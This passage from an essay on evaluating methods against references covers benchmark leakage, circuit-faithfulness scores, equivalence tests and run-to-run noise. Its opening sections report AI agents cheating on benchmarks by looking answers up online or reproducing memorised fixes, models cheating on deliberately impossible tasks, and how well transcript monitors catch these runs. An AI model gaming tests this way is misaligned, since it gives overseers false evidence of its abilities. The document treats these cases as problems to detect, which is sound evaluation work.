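Successes of this kind seem to be rare in ordinary tests. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI used an AI tool to search the centre's old transcripts for cheating and confirmed the cases by hand. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents succeeded by finding the solution online in at least 0.3% of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, they succeeded by looking up a later version of the code in at least 0.1%. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to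 cheat* reports rates from 7.8% to 14.1% for different models on security tasks in 2026. These figures include failed attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised the scores.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real open-source projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before it was repaired, and hidden tests decide whether the model's own repair works. The reference solution is the repair that human developers made. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) argues that people should stop using the benchmark because many tests reject correct repairs and models have seen some of the solutions.

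To check the tests, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a specific detail, such as the name of a function, that a correct repair doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
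| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, a model without access to the answers could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

A model that has memorized the original repair can pass such tests because it can supply the required name or feature. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning roughly identified the later version of the software that had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

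OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Each model reproduced the human repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

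This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points each gained from it. OpenAI also found signs that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but this could be because repairs to popular software are copied widely and models may be better at repairing popular software anyway.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same procedure had found less contamination there and no model had reproduced a complete repair. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Its review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, about 30 of which had tests that were too lenient. If the other 170 could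 not be passed honestly, the highest possible honest score would be 77%, and the models at 80.3% must have passed at least 25 or so of them in some other way. They may have memorized the solutions or guessed what the tests required.

### Signs of leakage

A margin over the reference can be too large to be real. For example, a kernel that has to move 3 gigabytes of data on a chip that can move 3,000 gigabytes per second needs at least 1 millisecond. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds, a speed-up of more than 2 times is impossible. Few tasks have such a firm limit, and on the rest a surprising margin may be genuine, or the reference may be weak. A small margin doesn't show that a method is sound either, since selecting lucky seeds adds only a few points.

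Leakage of particular questions should raise the score only on those questions. Scale AI found that models were looking up test answers online, and NIST reports that their performance fell by about 15% when Scale blocked a website that hosted many of the tests. When researchers can't block access to the answers, they can compare exposed and unexposed questions, but the exposed ones may be older or easier. Testing a second model that saw neither group helps correct for this. If the suspected model scores 80% on exposed questions and 65% on the others, while the clean model scores 70% and 66%, then about 11 points of the suspected model's 15-point gap need an explanation other than difficulty. This comparison can't detect a shortcut that affects the whole dataset, because there are no unexposed questions to compare.

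Reproducing the reference's mistakes is stronger evidence that a method obtained the answers, especially if the mistakes are arbitrary. Suppose the answer key is wrong on ten questions with four options each, and a model also gets all ten wrong. If it picked among the three wrong options at random, it would match the key on all ten about once in 59,000 times. But models don't err at random, and as with ImageNet, they can reproduce wrong labels they have never seen. If the key has no mistakes, this check can't detect anything.

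Researchers can also create the mistakes on purpose. NIST describes work by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that turned common benchmarks into impossible ones, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. This measures how often a model cheats when there is no honest solution, and it may cheat less often on ordinary tasks.

A fresh test removes the advantage of memorised answers and lucky selection, so a lead that came from them should disappear. The reference has to take the new test too, because the new questions may be harder. Even a drop relative to the reference doesn't prove leakage, since a method that never had the answers may work only on one kind of data. A lead that survives doesn't rule out leakage or shortcuts either. The shortcuts in the automated researchers' data persisted when the questions changed, and an agent that can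 look up one set of answers may be able to look up the next. In *EvilGenie (2025)*, a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, extra hidden tests did little to improve detection, while a language model that judged the agents' solutions was good at detecting clear cases.

Transcripts can settle many cases that scores leave open, but models that monitor them also raise false alarms. METR found that the best monitoring models caught 80 to 90% of problem runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. If 20 of 1,000 runs involved cheating, such a monitor would catch 16 to 18 of them and also flag 49 honest runs, so a person would still have to read the flagged transcripts. A transcript also can't show that a model memorised an answer in training, unless the model mentions where the answer came from.

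## How to design a score relative to a reference

Researchers can explain a surprising lead over a reference much more easily if they planned for one before running the test. They first need to decide whether the reference is a baseline to beat or a target to match, because exceeding a target can be an error.

If the reference is a target, the score should be a distance that is smallest for the reference and grows when a method deviates in either direction. With any other score, a method can do better than the reference, which gives developers an incentive to overshoot. Researchers should also take the absolute value of each deviation before averaging, as in the average gap used in unlearning, so that a shortfall on one task can't cancel an excess on another.

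If the aim is to improve on the reference, researchers need an independent measure instead, since a distance counts every improvement as an error.

Some projects need both kinds of score, and it is best to report them separately. Suppose a company rates compressed models by their accuracy minus half the share of answers that changed. A model that gains 2 points and changes 4% of answers gets the same total as one that changes nothing, but only the second is a drop-in replacement. In the unlearning competition, extra accuracy could similarly make up for poor forgetting. If the company needs a single ranking, it can exclude models that change too many answers and rank the rest by accuracy.

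### Circuits that outperform the whole network

Interpretability researchers try to find which parts of a neural network perform a given task. They treat the network as a graph, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a part of this graph that is supposed to account for the network's behaviour on the task.

One common task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Paul went out, and Paul gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". To test a circuit, researchers run the network on this sentence but replace the signals on all edges outside the circuit with signals from an altered sentence, for example one whose answer is "Paul". They then measure m, the network's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Paul". From this they calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

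f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full network) − m(empty))

Let m measure performance on the task. A circuit's faithfulness is its gain in m over the empty circuit, divided by the full network's gain over the empty circuit. The empty circuit is the network with the signals on all its edges replaced. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components work against the right answer. Suppose m(empty) is 0, the helpful components add 6 to m and the others subtract 2. The full network then has an m of 4, while a circuit with only the helpful components has 6, so its faithfulness is 1.5. That circuit performs the task better than the network does, but it is a poor explanation of the network because it leaves out the components that lower m. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.20 for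 another.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore replaced faithfulness with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures performance, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit is from the full network:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a fraction k of the network's edges, and k runs from 0 to 1. The researchers test ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and estimate the areas from the results. A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0.

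The invented example below uses three sizes and plain averages instead of areas. Again, m is 4 for the full network and 0 for the empty circuit.

| | m at the three sizes | Faithfulness | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Method A | 3.2, 3.6, 4.0 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Method B | 4.8, 8.0, 6.4 | 1.2, 2.0, 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Method C | 2.0, 4.0, 6.0 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

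Method B is best at finding components that help with the task, and method A is best at reproducing the network. Method C has the same CPR as the full network, but only because its errors cancel.

On the benchmark's sentence task with the model Gemma 2, one method has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single series of circuits could earn both scores, because CMD is always at least the difference between CPR and 1, which here is 2.20. Mueller and colleagues built different circuits for the two scores. For CPR they chose the edges with the most helpful estimated effects, and for CMD the edges with the largest estimated effects in either direction.

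*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises a method for correctly identifying harmful components, because the method then includes them in its small circuits, which lowers f. This is a good reason not to use CMD to test whether a method finds important components. The objection matters less if the aim is a small circuit that behaves like the whole network, since a circuit with too many harmful components doesn't behave that way.

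Neither score measures whether a method found the right edges, because nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model. For an independent check, Mueller and colleagues trained a network with a known circuit and calculated the probability that a method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. A method that tests edges one at a time had the best CPR and CMD for the sentence task on GPT-2, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, below the 0.44 for random rankings. The researchers suggest they may have given this slow method too few examples. Even so, its good scores on one network did not guarantee that it would find the right edges in another.

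### How much the reference varies

Few references reproduce their own results exactly, so researchers should measure how much the reference varies between runs before they interpret a small difference. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, sampled an unmodified language model twice on each of 220 prompts and had another model rate the replies on a seven-point scale. The average difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08, which is consistent with the true difference of zero. But on 40 hard mathematics and programming tasks, the two samples had the same outcome, right or wrong, on only 31. A compressed model that agreed with the original on 31 of these tasks would show no sign of damage.

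Kaplan compared each compressed version with the average of two samples from the original. With a single sample, an unlucky draw would have made every compressed version look better.

Beating a few runs of the reference is weak evidence that a method is better. If the method is exactly as good as the reference and varies in the same way, one run of it has a 1/(k + 1) chance of beating all k runs of the reference. That chance is one in six with five reference runs and falls to 5% only with 19.

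The repeated runs also have to vary every source of chance that matters. For a finished model, resampling its answers may be enough, but a claim about a training procedure requires retraining with new seeds. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two popular compression methods that each use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's numbers. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a different sample changed which method did better.

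### Comparing both on the same questions

Suppose a reference gets 80% of 2,000 questions right and a method gets 81%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the two had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points.

They answered the same questions, though, so only those that exactly one of them got right matter, as in McNemar's test. If the method alone is right on 138 and the reference alone on 118, then

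standard error = √(138 + 118) / 2,000 = 0.8 points

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends paired comparisons because they reduce noise without requiring more questions. Miller also warns that related questions, such as several about the same passage, are not independent evidence. Accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on one reading test.

Ratios need intervals too, and it is easiest to calculate them with logarithms. The method's recovery is 81/80, or 101.25%. For paired results, the standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is roughly

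√( (138 + 118) / (1,620 × 1,600) ) = 0.0099

where 1,620 and 1,600 are the numbers of questions each got right. The 90% interval for the recovery is then 99.6% to 102.9%.

When a score measures the share of a gap closed, as performance gap recovered (PGR) does, the floor is also uncertain. Researchers can estimate the ratio's uncertainty by resampling the questions with replacement and recalculating the floor, the method's score, the reference's score and the ratio each time. If the gap is small, reporting the difference in points is better.

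### Testing for equivalence

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a method matches its reference, because a small test can miss a real difference. To claim a match, researchers have to show that the difference is smaller than a margin they chose in advance.

The standard procedure comes from drug trials. A generic drug should produce about the same concentration in the blood as the original, so too high a concentration is as much a failure as one that is too low. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed the "two one-sided tests" for this purpose (Tóthfalusi, Endrényi and Chow, 2014, *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products*). Volunteers take both drugs at different times, and researchers compare the logarithms of the concentrations. One test checks whether the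 data rule out a concentration that is too low, and the other checks whether they rule out one that is too high. The generic passes only if the data rule out both.

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie within the margin. The FDA has recommended the procedure since 1992, usually with limits of 80% and 125% for the ratio of the averages, according to its draft guideline *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022). These limits are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, since 0.8 is 1/1.25. The final version of the guideline appeared in May 2026.

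For the method with 81%, let the margin be 2 points. The 90% interval is

1 ± 1.645 × 0.8, or about −0.3 to 2.3

This result doesn't show equivalence, because the interval extends beyond 2, or superiority, because the interval includes 0. The data rule out that the method is worse by 2 points or more, since the result would then be at least 3.75 standard errors from the truth. They don't rule out that it is better by 2 points or more, because the result is only 1.25 standard errors below a 2-point advantage. If the reference is a baseline and the method is cheaper, knowing that it isn't worse by 2 points may be enough. If the reference is a target, we still don't know whether the method matches it closely enough.

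The table compares this result with three others, again with a margin of 2 points.

| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Equivalence shown? | Superiority shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.3 to 2.3 | No | No |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 0.8 | −1.3 to 1.3 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.7 to 4.3 | No | Yes |

The second row is consistent because a method can be better by an amount too small to matter. For four language models, *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, detected a difference between the two languages, but it was at most 4.8 points, well within its margin of 10.

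#### How many questions this takes

The number of questions needed depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. If this share is d, the margin is m and the models are truly equal, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² · d / m²

In the example, d is 12.8% and m is 2%, so n is about 2,700. Singh's tables of required questions use 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives only about a 60% chance of passing, because an unlucky result can fail the test in either direction. If the method is truly 1 point better, it is only 1 point from the margin, and the test needs about 7,900 questions.

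Equivalence can be easier to show on a harder test. In Singh's data, showing it takes nearly three times as many questions on MMLU as on GPQA, a much harder science test, because compression changes the outcome on more of MMLU's questions.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had a margin declared in advance, and none was released with the individual answers others would need to check it.

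Even a successful equivalence test shows only that the averages are similar. Tóthfalusi and colleagues point out that two drugs can have the same average concentration even if some patients absorb more of one and some more of the other. The same happens with models. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons, of which 145 showed no difference in accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Researchers who want a drop-in replacement should therefore also report how many answers changed.

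#### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the largest difference that would not matter in use. If a service answers 10,000 questions a day, a margin of 2 percentage points allows 200 more wrong answers a day, and the people who run the service can decide whether they would accept that.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires researchers to fix the margin before the trial and justify it medically. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a harmful difference, they should say so instead of choosing a margin they can achieve. By contrast, *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compared exam questions, set its margin at 0.2 standard deviations partly because 0.1 would have required impractically large samples.

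The choice of margin can change the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models that differ in how they pass text between their parts. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the training loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. Reporting several margins, as this paper does, lets readers apply their own standard, but researchers should still say in advance which margin they will use to draw their conclusion.

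### Capping a ratio at 1

Some researchers cap every ratio at 1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does this for circuit faithfulness, to avoid overstating the average. With a cap, a method gains nothing by exceeding the reference, and exceeding it on one task can't make up for falling short on another.

But capping the score at 1 hides evidence that a method differs from its reference. Circuits with a faithfulness of 1 and 3.48 get the same score, although the second is very different from the full network. Capping also makes noise look like a shortfall. A method that equals its reference on average but scores 0.95 half the time and 1.05 the other half gets a capped average of 0.975. A second run of the reference would lose points in the same way.

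It is safer to publish the uncapped scores alongside the capped ones, and to investigate any that exceed 1 by more than noise would explain. If the reference is a target, the distance from it is a better score than a capped ratio, because distance penalises overshooting.

### Control entries

Researchers can test a score by entering contestants whose results they can predict:

| Entry | Expected result | If the result differs |
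|---|---|---|
| The reference's stored outputs | A distance of 0 or a ratio of 1 | There is an error in the scoring |
| A second run of the reference | Within the noise band | The setup differs between runs, or the noise band is too narrow |
| A trivial method | Close to the floor | The score rewards something easy |
| A deliberately weakened reference | Clearly worse | The test is too insensitive to show equivalence |
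| A method with access to the answers | A very high score, with an alarm from the leakage checks | The checks can miss leakage |

The trivial method can score well above 0. In the circuit benchmark, randomly ranked edges have a CPR of about 0.25 because the largest "circuit" is always the full network, where faithfulness is 1. If faithfulness stays at 0 until half the edges are included and then rises steadily to 1, the area under the curve is ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

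A weakened reference matters most for claims of equivalence. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial that can't detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, and suggests adding a placebo group as a check where ethical. Kaplan (2026) gives an example of a similar problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which trained a reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share of harmful advice from none to all. With up to three-quarters harmful advice, the model answered safety questions no worse than a model trained only on correct advice. But when Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. Someone who tested it only with reasoning switched on would have concluded that the training had no effect.

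#### Equal treatment

A baseline or ceiling should get the same tuning budget as the method. Otherwise the method can gain from its luckiest setting while the reference gets a single run, as in the weak-to-strong experiments with scores above 100%. This doesn't apply to a fixed target, because tuning it would change what the method has to match.

The method and the reference also need the same scoring rules. In one of Singh's tests, changing how the software extracted the final answer from a model's text raised the model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the text was the same.

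Developers should choose between versions on one set of data and keep another for a single final score. If they adjust the method after seeing that score, they need a new set. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for the circuit benchmark, with names and objects that don't occur in the public sentences. This guards against circuits that fit only familiar examples, though repeated submissions could still gradually make the set a less reliable test.

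### What to do about a surprising lead

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort and save the fresh data for last, because researchers can use it only once. In an invented example, a company has trained a small model to replace a large one that sorts customer emails by department. The small model learned from the large model's answers and from labels that staff gave to old emails. On 2,000 test emails with staff labels, the large model gets 85.0% right and the small one 89.0%.

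1. Decide what role the reference plays. The company wants emails to reach the right department, and nothing depends on the large model's particular mistakes, so the large model is a baseline. If it were a target, the company would have to explain every change beyond the noise band, including the improvements.

2. Measure the noise. The small model was the best of five training runs, which average 88.5%, while the large model's score hardly varies. The company continues with a typical run, and the lead falls to 3.5 points.

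3. Strengthen the reference. The developers had tried 20 settings for the small model but had given the large one a single hastily written instruction. With the same amount of tuning, the large model gets 86.5%, which leaves a lead of 2 points, or 40 emails. Exactly one of the models is right on 180 emails, so the standard error is about 0.7 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

4. Use an independent measure. The company's records show which department finally dealt with each email. By this measure, the small model gets 87.6% right and the large one 87.4%, a lead of only 4 emails.

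5. Read the disagreements case by case. Two employees read the 180 emails without knowing which model gave which answer. In 18 of them, staff had wrongly labelled a complaint as a general enquiry. The small model had learned this habit from the old labels, while the large model had chosen the right department. Correcting each label takes a point from the small model and gives one to the large model, which accounts for the 36 emails by which the lead shrank.

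6. Look for leakage. Sixty of the test emails belong to conversations that also appear in the training data, where an earlier reply names the department. The small model is ahead by 9 on these and behind by 5 on the other 1,940.

7. Test on fresh data. The company collects 4,000 new emails and decides beforehand on a margin of 1 point. The small model alone is right on 178 and the large model alone on 182. The difference is −0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 0.7, so the two are equivalent within the margin.

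The 4-point lead has disappeared, but the small model is still useful because it is about as accurate as the large one and cheaper to run. In another case, a lead could remain after all seven steps, which would give the company good evidence of an improvement on emails of this kind.

### What no design can prevent

Any fixed score becomes less informative when developers optimise hard enough against it, as happened with reward models and the FID. A second measure delays this, but developers who select their methods by both scores can exploit the flaws of both. Evaluators therefore have to replace their tests from time to time. When they do, they should run the reference and several older methods on both the old and new versions. Otherwise they can't tell whether scores fell because the new test is harder or because the old scores were inflated.

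Some tasks have no independent measure. People's opinions may be the only way to judge which of two poems is better, for example. Researchers also increasingly have to evaluate models that are more capable than the models that judge them. Kaplan argues that this is less of a problem when the aim is only to detect a change, because a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after. But they don't cancel if the change involves something the judge can't recognise. Even a reliable finding that a model has changed doesn't show that it has become better than its reference in ways that neither the judge nor the people checking it can assess.
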